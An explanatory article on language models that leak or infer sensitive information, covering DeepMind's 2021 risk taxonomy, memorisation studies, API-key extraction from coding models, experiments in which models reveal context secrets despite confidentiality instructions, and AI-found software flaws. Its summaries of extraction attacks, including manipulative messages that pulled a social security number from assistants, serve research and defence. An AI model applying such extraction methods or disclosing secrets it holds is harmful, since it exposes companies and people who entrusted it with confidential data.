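# Language models that leak or infer sensitive information: trade secrets, security flaws and hazardous knowledge

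## What the 2021 report says about sensitive information

A language model is a statistical model of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, such as web pages and books, until it can assign a probability to any sequence of words. To produce new text, a program starts from a prompt, which is text supplied by the user or developer, and draws words from those probabilities. Chatbots and coding assistants both work this way. Because training pushes the model to match the language of its training data, its answers can repeat facts from that data. Most of these facts are harmless, but some could do harm if revealed, such as a company's trade secret, a password, an unrepaired flaw in a computer system, or a military plan. A capable enough model might also infer such a secret from scattered documents that never state it.

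In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, included this risk in a list of 21. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) groups the risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and a mixed area for automation, access and the environment. The researchers wanted to help laboratories make responsible decisions, inform public discussion and guide work on remedies. They illustrated each risk with an invented exchange between a user and a model, and labelled it "observed" if the problem was well documented or "anticipated" if its likelihood and circumstances still needed study.

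The authors did this work between autumn 2020 and summer 2021. They did not weigh benefits, and they excluded risks that depend on abilities several steps beyond the models of the time. The seventh risk in their unnumbered list is "Risks from leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information". It is the last of three information hazards, and the two before it concern privacy.

### Harm from true information

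The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False information can also do harm, for example by persuading people that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but Bostrom set such cases aside as obvious.

Bostrom named more than thirty types of hazard, and four of them fit language models well. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, for example, might be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to certain facts, even if they are already public. A government that keeps talking about the attack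 it fears most shortens an attacker's search for the best method. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull, sold in huge numbers in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that another firm obtains a company's know-how, perhaps by hiring away its staff, and so weakens the company's position.

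Information can cause harm that nobody intended. Bostrom's plainest example is a job applicant who loses out because a rival knew more. Weidinger and colleagues applied this point to language models, which can damage a business by revealing its trade secrets even when the designers meant well and the user made no mistake. Whether information counts as a hazard also depends on whose harm matters. Police who learn where a criminal is hiding will harm the criminal, and Bostrom regarded that as a hazard only from the criminal's point of view.

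The attention hazard is a concern with language models because they can sift and combine published material much faster than a person can. Even an answer containing only public facts may direct an attacker to the one weakness worth trying.

### The entry and its examples

Weidinger and colleagues labelled this risk "anticipated" and began the entry with a question a user might ask a model: "What is NASA's biggest ongoing security vulnerability?" Instead of writing a reply, they noted in brackets that the model "discloses true classified information inferred from large-scale document analysis". The imagined model therefore deduced the weakness from a large number of documents about NASA, without having seen the secret itself.

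According to the description below the example, a model may repeat sensitive information from its training data and so expose something that was out of the user's reach, either because the user had no access to the data or because they lacked the tools to search it. In the second case, the information may even be public. A document that sits unread among millions on the web is hidden for most practical purposes until a model can recite it on request.

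The other route is deduction. The 2021 report says that models may in future be able to reveal secrets, such as a military strategy, by triangulating data, which means working out an unknown fact from several known ones. For example, a manufacturer might advertise for battery chemists and apply for permission to build a large new plant, while a mining firm reports an unusual order for lithium. Together, these three documents suggest that the manufacturer is planning an electric car, though none of them mentions one.

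Leaking means giving out information that the model has seen, and inferring means correctly deducing information that no document available to the model states. According to the entry on inferring private information, the difference matters because the causes are entirely separate, even though the victim may not notice any difference. A leak happens because the model acts as a "storage device" for its training data, whatever task it performs, and technical changes to training may prevent leaks. A harmful inference tends to be tied to a specific application, and the remedy may be to stop the model from making that type of inference.

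The 2021 report has separate entries for leaking and inferring private information, and labels leaking "observed" and inferring "anticipated". For sensitive information, it labels both "anticipated". This seems too cautious about leaking, even on the report's own evidence. It notes earlier that memorisation, the storing of training text in a form the model can reproduce, also affects sensitive text other than private information, such as copyrighted material.

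The 2021 report includes hypothetical examples in which true information could hurt users who mean no harm. In one, a person asks a model about methods of suicide. A truthful reply would miss the chance to recommend a helpline and may contribute to self-harm. In another, a model infers a severe diagnosis and announces it. A doctor could offer support and advice on what to do next, whereas the bare news from a model might cause greater distress, or even a stress reaction such as a heart attack. Hospitals already manage such news with care. In neonatal intensive care, staff commonly give frail elderly relatives only some of the bad news, or only good news, until a support network is in place.

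The report's example involving malicious users builds on a 2020 finding by Wallace and colleagues that the training data of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, included online discussions of program code. Such discussions, for instance on the code-sharing site GitHub, may describe a security gap that remains open after many replies. The DeepMind authors conjectured that a model trained on them might point an attacker to the gap, but Wallace and colleagues had shown only that the discussions were in the data.

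The last example is about manipulation. A user asks which members of parliament would be most likely to take a bribe to pass a law, and the model infers a good answer from past voting records and other information.

### When disclosure protects

Weidinger and colleagues ended the entry by cautioning that correctly inferring sensitive information is not always hazardous, because transparency can also protect against harm. For example, a model might deduce from public filings that a factory is poisoning a river, exposing a business secret that most people would want known. Weidinger and colleagues called the ethics of secrecy controversial and dependent on context, whether in national security, trade or science. They doubted that any simple remedy would avoid creating new forms of censorship or making useful information inaccessible. Researchers can decide case by case whether to publish a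 dataset, but Weidinger and colleagues thought that such control may be impossible for information that a model leaks.

Bostrom had been even more sceptical of suppression. He wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the information's benefits far outweigh its harms. When the danger comes from partial information, supplying more may help. He also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders who owe their power mainly to their access to classified material. Concealing information therefore requires more justification than calling it a hazard, and developers who write rules for a model must work out that justification in advance, for whole classes of questions.

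### Where the entry meets its neighbours

Two of the entry's examples, the diagnosis and the politicians open to bribes, concern identifiable people, and the two preceding entries already cover such information as private information. For the seventh entry to have a subject of its own, sensitive information has to mean non-personal information whose disclosure can do harm, such as trade secrets, credentials, security flaws and state secrets. Under this definition, an employer's unreleased product design is sensitive information, while an employee's home address and the diagnosis are private information. The politicians are harder to classify, because the inference is about individuals but the main victim of a successful bribe is the public. The word "sensitive" does not settle such cases, since Weidinger and colleagues also applied it to a person's religion or sexual orientation.

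The report treats harm from true information as an information hazard and harm from false information as misinformation. A correct diagnosis given without support is an information hazard. The report's example of misinformation is a model that blames a hangover for a user's sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, which can be signs of an aneurysm. Users may be unable to tell whether an answer is true. The report explains that a language model estimates how likely a sentence is, and a likely sentence need not be true. A model asked for a secret may well invent one. An invented security flaw exposes nothing, but it can still waste people's time. The report cites work by Ranade and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 could write fake reports of cyber threats that expert analysts believed. An alarming answer is therefore not evidence of a leak until someone checks it.

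What the model supplies distinguishes the seventh entry from the malicious-use area better than the user's intent does. The report defines the malicious-use area by people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, but the seventh entry includes malicious users too. A model that reveals an existing hole in the computer systems of the Panama Canal Authority discloses a truth, whereas a model that writes a virus to attack those systems, which is the report's example of malicious use, makes a tool. Some overlap remains, and the report acknowledges it by referring readers of the bribery example to its entry on fraud and manipulation.

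Hazardous knowledge doesn't fit well into any category in DeepMind's 2021 report. It is technical knowledge that helps someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and it need not be secret. Bostrom had pointed out in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the Spanish flu virus were in the public domain. A model that explains how to use such material is hardly leaking secrets, but the information is still hazardous in Bostrom's sense. The report covers weapons under malicious use, where it is concerned with computer code.

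### Revisions since 2021

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a conference paper with largely the same authors, removed the seventh entry and reduced the information hazards to two entries. It now classed "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" as observed, based on evidence that included Copilot, a coding assistant that had given out working access keys. "Compromising privacy or security by correctly inferring sensitive information" was still classed as anticipated.

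This change corrected the label on leaking, but it removed nearly all discussion of non-personal secrets. The introduction to the area mentions trade secrets, and the word "security" appears in one heading, but almost everything under the two headings is about people: their phone numbers, political orientation, age and relapses into addiction. The sentence about triangulating a military or business secret reappears among the evidence for leaking, although it is a forecast about inference. The NASA question and the warning about censorship are gone. The distinction from misinformation is also less clear, because the new text adds that a false inference can do harm if people believe it and act on it.

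Other researchers had trouble with the categories too. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) describes risk cards, a format for documenting how a model's output can do harm. One example card covers leaked prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model and may regard as intellectual property. The card places this risk under the 2021 entry on "correctly inferring private information". But such a prompt is not information about a person, and the model infers nothing when it repeats one. The prompt is part of the model's context, the text it receives while in use, so this is a leak of sensitive information. The card describes the conditions for harm more carefully. The prompt has to be the real one, and it has to reach someone who then exploits it.

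A DeepMind team restored the separate entry later that year as "dissemination of dangerous information". In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) extended the scheme from text to images, audio and video, and listed this entry next to "privacy infringement". They defined the restored entry as the leaking, generation or correct inference of "hazardous or sensitive information that could pose a security threat". They marked their example, a model that produces instructions for a novel biohazard, as hypothetical, while their privacy example was a real leak of credit card details.

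Under the new definition, a trade secret whose loss costs a company money but threatens nobody's security would no longer belong in the entry, while published knowledge about pathogens could. The word "generating" also covers information that nobody had before, such as the design of a new pathogen. The entry is still hard to separate from malicious use, because Weidinger and colleagues kept a separate entry there for help with cyberattacks, weapon development and security breaches. A user who asks about a biohazard in order to build it would seem to fall under both entries. The team also surveyed the safety tests it knew of by October 2023 and found them especially scarce in three areas, including information and safety harms.

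*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a widely used reference work from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps the 2022 wording. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorts them by type of harm, using a taxonomy adapted from the 2022 one. It lists the loss of confidential intellectual property under "Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking, or correctly inferring sensitive information", and puts help with weapons under malicious use and dangerous capabilities.

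## Leaking: secrets repeated from training data or from the context

### How a model stores a rare string

A language model learns from text one token (a word, part of a word or single character) at a time. At each position, the training program checks the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable there. Most of these adjustments also help the model predict other text, because grammar and common facts recur across documents.

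A random string is different, because nothing else in the data helps to predict it. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The door code is 482913". At first, the model can at best give each digit a probability of about one in ten. Its predictions can improve only if those six digits become more likely after those words. Each repetition of the sentence in training changes the parameters in that direction, while training on other text partly undoes the change. The model is therefore more likely to retain a string if it appears in many documents, or if training repeats the same data many times.

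In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in the small networks of the time. They added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news, then trained a model on the collection, which was too large for the model to store in full. When they typed the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. Training for too long was not the cause. In a related test, memorisation peaked when the model was best at predicting text it had not seen, and the standard techniques against overtraining did not prevent it.

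To measure memorisation, Carlini and colleagues ranked all possible secrets by how likely the model considered them, and looked up the position of the true one. They called the result exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, and log₂ of a million is about 19.9. If the model ranks the true code first, the second term is zero and the exposure is 19.9, the maximum. At rank 1,000, the exposure is about 10. At rank 500,000 it is 1, which is typical of a code that was not in the training data. Someone guessing at random would need about 500,000 attempts on average, while someone following the model's ranking would need 1,000 if the true code is at rank 1,000. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of attempts needed when following the ranking.

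In one experiment with a nine-digit number, exposure was 3 after one pass through the data and 8 after three. It jumped whenever the program reached the number, then tended to fall gradually until the program reached it again. The amount of other data also matters. In Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, a random phrase inserted 10,000 times among about a billion word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, and very rare phrases left no measurable trace.

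More recent work shows how much the effect of repetition varies between models. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) further trained small existing models on data in which email addresses and phone numbers appeared between one and 50 times. They could recover at least half of the secrets from Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B at ten repetitions, but from Gemma-3-1B only at 50. These secrets are personal identifiers, but the training program processes them like any other string, so the result should carry over to passwords and access keys. It's less informative about secrets that people write in ordinary prose and word differently each time.

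### Leaked access keys

The best evidence on non-personal secrets concerns API keys, strings that let a program use an online service much as a password lets a person log in. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in code they publish, and developers train coding models on such code.

The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues relied on reports about Copilot from summer 2021. According to Fossbytes' *GitHub Copilot AI Is Generating And Giving Out Functional API Keys*, an engineer at the email company SendGrid asked the tool for keys and received some. GitHub's chief executive replied that they were "almost entirely fictional, synthesized from the training data", as Analytics Drift reported. A more convincing case appears in the blog post *GitHub Copilot and API Keys* (2021), which quotes the developer Linus Groh, who received a link to an Airbnb test site with a key in it. The key worked,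 and it stopped working when someone changed it. Groh did not know whether it came from public or private code.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, tested six code-completion tools on 18 types of credential. According to a summary by GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed credentials, Copilot's 8,127 suggestions yielded 2,702 strings in the format of a real key, though most of these may be made up. For ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues tested only types that could do no damage, such as credentials for test versions of payment services, and found two that worked.

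In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (September 2026), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues examined what an outsider can learn from a model's output alone. They trained three open models further on code containing 100 keys from each of five providers. On average, they recovered 35 keys per provider from two of the models and 49 from the third, with a range from 5 to 65. Between 2% and 24% of the plausible candidates were real, depending on the provider.

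The same team also tested three models in public use and recovered six keys: three from Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-Codex 5.3. They did not try the keys, but they found a public match for each one on GitHub. Keys are so long that a match by chance is practically impossible, so this is good evidence of memorisation. It doesn't show that the keys still work, and a dummy key that many programmers had copied from a manual would also produce a match.

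All six keys were already public, so it is debatable whether the models leaked anything. The 2021 report argues that a model can make information accessible to people who lack the means to search for it. That is only partly convincing for API keys, because a thief may do better to search GitHub directly. Huang and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that found credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub projects, with thousands of new ones every day. A model is more useful to a thief when the owner has deleted the page since training, or when the secret has no recognisable form and a searcher wouldn't know what to look for.

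### Trade secrets

None of these studies and news reports documents a model repeating a company's trade secret from its training data. Carlini and colleagues mentioned the possibility, but the secrets they planted were numbers and random words.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in May that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had exposed a credential on GitHub. The credential was for a service offering models that appeared to be custom-made for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X. An outsider might have been able to question those models about the companies' business. This comes close to a model leaking secrets, but the employee exposed the credential by mistake, and the report doesn't describe anyone obtaining a secret with it.

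When employees paste confidential text into a chatbot, the chatbot's provider receives the secret. The model leaks it only if the provider trains on that text and the model later repeats it to someone else. Such a leak is much harder to show for a trade secret than for a key, because a researcher can search for a key's fixed format or test whether the key works. Without a fixed format to search for, often only the owner of a manufacturing process could tell a true description of it from an invented one. An owner who recognised the process would have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such leaks don't happen.

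The consequences differ too. A company can cancel a leaked key within minutes, but it can't make its competitors forget a recipe.

### Secrets in the context

The 2021 entry did not cover secrets in the context. Companies now routinely put confidential material there, including developers' instructions, internal documents and login details for agents (models that carry out tasks using other software). A model can repeat this material word for word, and two studies from 2026 found that it can also reveal a secret without stating it.

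Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five leading models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked them to write a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and chose which one matched a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The secret word did not appear in any story, but the second copy chose correctly in 79% of trials for Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the secret was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

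GPT-5.4 scored 42%, significantly below chance, so its stories tended to look less like the secret than the alternative did. A stronger instruction to avoid every association with the word pushed most of the other models below chance as well. Opus, for example, hid "patience" by writing about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety miles an hour. An observer who knows that models do this can reverse the guess. The stronger instruction did make the exact word much harder to name without a pair of stories to choose from, cutting successes from 45 in 210 trials to two.

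Short jokes leaked nothing, mainly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only with Llama 4. The essay result matters for business use because a company's reports and emails are probably more like essays than stories. Holtzman and West point out that their secrets were single words, while real confidential information has more structure. They illustrate the danger with a financial assistant that is told not to mention that the company is short of capital, then fills a report on another subject with phrases about running out of money.

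In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep a random number secret, gave them harmless tasks such as listing other numbers, and trained a separate program to guess the secret from the answers. None of the models revealed the number when asked directly, but the program recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. For eight-digit secrets, it got at most 41% of the individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. Two of the models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

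The likely cause is avoidance, as with the stories. If a model lists two-digit numbers at random, each should appear about 1% of the time. A model keeping 47 secret may never write it, and the gap becomes visible over many lists. Models that avoided the secret more strongly also leaked more, although this correlation came mostly from the difference between the two resistant models and the rest. With Opus, the program's accuracy per digit was 5% when the confidentiality policy was a single terse line and 64% when it was long and emphatic.

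Open-ended writing tasks leaked almost nothing in this study but leaked the most in Holtzman and West's. The two results are compatible because a word such as "violin" can influence the plot of a story, whereas a number has little effect on a plot but a large effect on a list of numbers.

Fairoze and colleagues also tested two kinds of personal information. In one test, they could tell better than chance from Opus's routine answers whether the context included a particular fact about the user, such as a health condition. In the other, an attacker who could send manipulative messages to an AI assistant obtained a complete social security number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

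How far these results apply to business secrets depends on the form of the secret. A bank account number or the price in a takeover bid might leak in much the same way as a nine-digit social security number. However, the number-guessing program needs the secret's length, and the instructions have to single the secret out for protection. The test of personal facts resembles a competitor asking whether a merger is in the assistant's files, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer about something the competitor already suspects. Fairoze and colleagues did not test secrets in free text, such as a recipe or a strategy.

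### Redaction and deduplication

Redaction means removing secrets from the data before training. It works best for secrets with a fixed format, such as API keys. Carlini and colleagues recommended using it whenever possible, but warned that unknown formats and typing errors will always let some secrets through. They tried to detect secrets automatically by training two models on separate halves of the data and deleting sentences on which the models disagreed. This method missed some secrets, and it fails when the same secret appears in both halves. A filter has no pattern to search for when a trade secret is written in ordinary prose, and the people preparing the data may not know that the text is confidential.

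Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text. This should reduce memorisation, since repetition encourages it, and no one has to recognise a secret for it to work. But it can't help with a string that appears only once. Carlini and colleagues found that a small model could fully memorise a nine-digit number from a single sentence after many passes through the data. Deduplication also leaves in place different descriptions of the same secret.

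### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, A the training procedure, and S any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 2, for example, including a record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as probable, apart from the tiny allowance δ. A model trained on a secret that appears in only one record must therefore be much like a model trained without it. In practice, the training program caps each record's influence on each adjustment to the model and adds random noise.

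This works well in tests. Carlini and colleagues reduced the exposure of a planted number from 31 to about 3 or less. Noor and colleagues recovered no secrets from models trained with ε = 5, even after 50 repetitions, while capping without noise only delayed the leaks in some models.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues doubted that the method was practical for text collected from the web. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, have since shown that it is possible by training a billion-parameter model on such text from start to finish with ε ≤ 2. They found no memorised text in about a million samples. But the protection weakened the model, which was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a similar model without the protection.

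The guarantee also applies to only one record at a time, which weakens it for trade secrets. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. Suppose a company's manufacturing process appears in a manual, the minutes of several meetings and dozens of emails. Removing any one of these changes little, because the others still describe the process. Comparing training on all the documents with training on none of them requires applying the inequality once for each record. For ten records with ε = 2, the factor grows from e² to e²⁰, or about 485 million, a limit so loose that it rules out almost nothing. The same problem can affect a single document, because VaultGemma's data included some documents up to seven times and the guarantee counts each copy separately.

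Protection can hold even when the formal guarantee is weak. In tests by Noor and colleagues, the formal limit for 50 copies was meaningless, but the protection still held. However, they looked for exact strings, and Sinha and colleagues looked for near-copies of the training text. A model could pass both tests and still explain a manufacturing process in its own words, because differential privacy allows it to learn what many records have in common.

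A developer could instead treat all of a company's documents as one record. This would protect secrets that appear only in those documents, but the developer would have to know who owns each document, and the model would learn much less from any one company.

### Keeping secrets out of the context

All three remedies act on training, so they do not protect a secret that a company places in the context. Fairoze and colleagues concluded that confidentiality instructions and output filters are not enough to protect such a secret either. Holtzman and West had some success with a decoy, a second word for the model to focus on, but with most models the real secret remained detectable.

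The surest protection is to withhold the secret from the model. An agent that must log in to a service can have a separate program do it, so the password never enters the context. This doesn't work if the task is to summarise a confidential contract, because the model has to read it. In that case, the company can limit who sees the output.

To withhold a secret, users also need to know what a tool collects. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* describes a coding assistant that sent users' local files to its maker, including the full history of their code and the files where programmers usually keep passwords. The code history can contain keys that a programmer deleted long ago.

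## Inferring: secrets that no document states

A company can delete every sentence that states a secret and still lose the secret, if its remaining documents imply it. For a model to do harm by working out a secret in this way, four premises have to hold:

- Material available to the model implies the secret.
- The model can combine the pieces.
- The result is reliable enough for someone to act on.
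- Secrecy was what limited the harm.

The evidence for all four is strongest for software flaws and weakest for the military and business plans that Weidinger and colleagues had in mind in 2021.

### Harmless pieces of a secret

Long before language models existed, American officials argued in court that harmless facts can add up to a secret. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court relied on the theory when it let the National Security Agency refuse to say whether it had intercepted the plaintiffs' messages. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of research institutions because a knowledgeable observer could use them to work out which scientists had helped the agency. A 2009 executive order allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they revealed a connection that none did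 alone.

The mosaic theory is easy to abuse, because almost any fact might be part of some mosaic, and a judge who doesn't know the whole picture can hardly tell whether a given fact is. In 2005, the legal scholar David Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but objected that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could falsify.

How much other material reveals about a secret depends on the kind of secret. A randomly chosen password leaves no trace in other documents, so analyzing them won't recover it. Whether a program has a security flaw, by contrast, depends on its code, so anyone who can read the code has most of the evidence. Plans fall in between. An army that means to attack has to move fuel and field hospitals, and a firm with a new product has to hire people and order parts, but the same traces usually fit several plans. A firm that buys lithium, for example, may want it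 for electric cars or for grid storage batteries.

### Combining facts seen only in training

The pieces of a secret can appear in a model's training data or in its context. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts spread across the training data when none of them are in the context. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first to show that a model can recover an unstated fact this way and put it into words.

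The researchers chose five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They then wrote 25,225 training examples about the distance or compass direction between a code-named city and a known one. No example revealed which city a code name stood for. They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on such examples, then asked each copy what the code-named cities were, with no distances in the prompt. The copies gave the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer. When asked to pick a typical food from a list that included dishes of neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one a probability of 57% on average.

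This is literally triangulation. The distance from Sydney places the hidden city on a circle around Sydney. A circle around another known city crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance determines which one is correct. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, because a nearby city could make the answer obvious. They also added small errors to the distances, in case the model had memorised the real figures.

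GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both. This may be because of size, but the two models could also differ in design and training.

Both models were unreliable when the hidden fact was more complex. In one task, GPT-3.5 saw inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic rules. It could usually write out a simple rule such as "add 14" but had trouble with rules that combined multiplication and addition. Another task showed that a model can evidently learn to use a pattern without being able to state it. The examples came from a mixture of two unnamed rules, and GPT-3.5 learned to imitate the mixture almost perfectly. When asked which two rules were in it, the model did poorly, though better than chance.

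The experiment was also easier than real life. Each hidden city had 5,045 examples, all similarly worded and with the same label. Documents that bear on a secret project are few, varied and mixed in with unrelated text, and some may be misleading. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to piece together dangerous facts this way, but noted that the variety of ordinary training data might help as well as hinder them.

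Later work on a newer model gave mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample replies. "Pangolin" always replies in German, "Albatross" gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies from one chatbot in the context, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but struggled with the other two, and it became less likely to answer "Axolotl" after seeing Axolotl's replies. This is a weak result, because the puzzle needs only one step, from a habit to a name. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that neither study shows the limits of late-2026 models.

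### Combining documents in the context

An agent can combine facts more easily by searching for documents, bringing them into its context and writing out its reasoning step by step. Treutlein and colleagues tested a version of this with GPT-3.5 by placing up to 200 examples in the prompt. The model did worse than when it was trained on the examples, and it essentially failed the city task. However, they did not let it write out its reasoning, which agents normally do, so the result is weak evidence about agents.

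Removing material from the training data does not stop an agent from finding the same material online, but a developer can inspect the agent's searches and notes. A conclusion that a model forms during training leaves no such record, and people may discover it only when somebody asks a question that reveals it.

### Security flaws

A real case now partly resembles the 2021 report's invented question about NASA's biggest weakness. On 19 September 2025 the Californian company AISLE told the maintainers of CryptoLib, software that protects messages between spacecraft and ground stations, about a flaw its AI analyser had found. According to AISLE's own account, Fort's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*, a developer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had added the faulty code three years earlier, and it had gone unnoticed through reviews, tests and a major reorganisation of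 the code. One of the maintainers, Donovan Ice, proposed a fix the day AISLE reported the flaw. The corrected version came out on 22 September and the public notice a day later.

The official record, MITRE's *CryptoLib command Injection vulnerability in initialize_kerberos_keytab_file_login()* (2025), cites an advisory in NASA's code repository as confirmation. NIST's *CVE-2025-59534 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's database of flaws, also lists 1.4.2 as the fixed version.

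The case differs from the invented exchange in almost every detail. Luigino Camastra, a researcher at AISLE, chose one program and ran the analyser on it, while the imagined user asks an open question about all of NASA. The analyser examined source code that anyone could read and did not have to infer a classified fact from a mass of documents. AISLE told the people who could repair the flaw and kept quiet until they had, whereas the imagined model answers whoever asks. There is also no reason to think that this was NASA's biggest weakness. MITRE lists its severity as 7.3 out of 10, and an attacker would have needed access to the machine itself. The record listed no known exploitation when it appeared.

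News coverage overstated AI's role. The headline of Space.com's *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* credits AI with both finding and fixing the flaw, but according to AISLE's own timeline, Ice wrote the fix.

How much inference the discovery took is also debatable. Fort explains the three-year delay by saying that the danger is apparent only to someone who follows certain settings through several files, which would make the flaw a small mosaic. But Fort also calls the underlying mistake well known, and the risky step is in a single function. A careful reader might have suspected the flaw from that function alone and needed the other files only to confirm that nothing checked the settings. AISLE sells the analyser, so it benefits if the discovery seems difficult.

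Better evidence on general models came in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could fix important software before similarly capable models became widely available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. In tests that mostly measured attack-building, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

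Finding flaws is closer to inferring a secret, and here the gain was less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The release of Mythos Preview may explain the rise, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use, and that much extra searching might have raised the count even with an older model. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it had gone further than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models had already been very good.

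AISLE went further and claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. A critic in the discussion around *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that the small models had received hints. The critic said that without hints, even leading models missed the same flaws in an experiment by the security company Semgrep. If so, much of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look, and a model that only named the right file would already have given an attacker most of the help. This would be an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

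### Checking the answer

Security flaws are unusually easy to confirm, because a researcher can run the program and see what happens. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at building attacks, which show whether a suspected flaw is real.

Most secrets have no such test. An outsider who asks a model when an army will attack cannot check whether the date it gives is right. The answer may be a sensible but wrong guess, and it will probably read as well as a correct one.

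The rarer a secret is, the larger the share of a model's accusations that are false. Suppose that ten of 1,000 factories secretly make a banned chemical, and that a model judges any factory correctly 90% of the time. It will flag nine of the ten guilty factories and 99 of the 990 innocent ones, so only nine of its 108 accusations, about one in twelve, are true. Whether that is reliable enough depends on how the list is used. An intelligence service would benefit greatly from having to watch only 108 factories instead of 1,000, but a newspaper that printed the list would falsely accuse the owners of 99 factories.

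A hash can help with one part of the problem. It is a short code computed from a text, and it is practically impossible to recover the text from the code. According to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Anthropic published hashes of descriptions of flaws it had not yet disclosed. Once the descriptions come out, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that Anthropic had those texts when it published the hashes. Until then, outsiders have to trust that the flaws exist.

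### How much secrecy was protecting

In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that it could restrict even public information once someone had combined it in a dangerous form. It dropped the case only after a newspaper printed a similar account. The article revealed a principle that officials wanted to protect, but secrecy was probably not the largest obstacle to building a bomb, since a reader who understood the principle still had no plutonium and no weapons factory.

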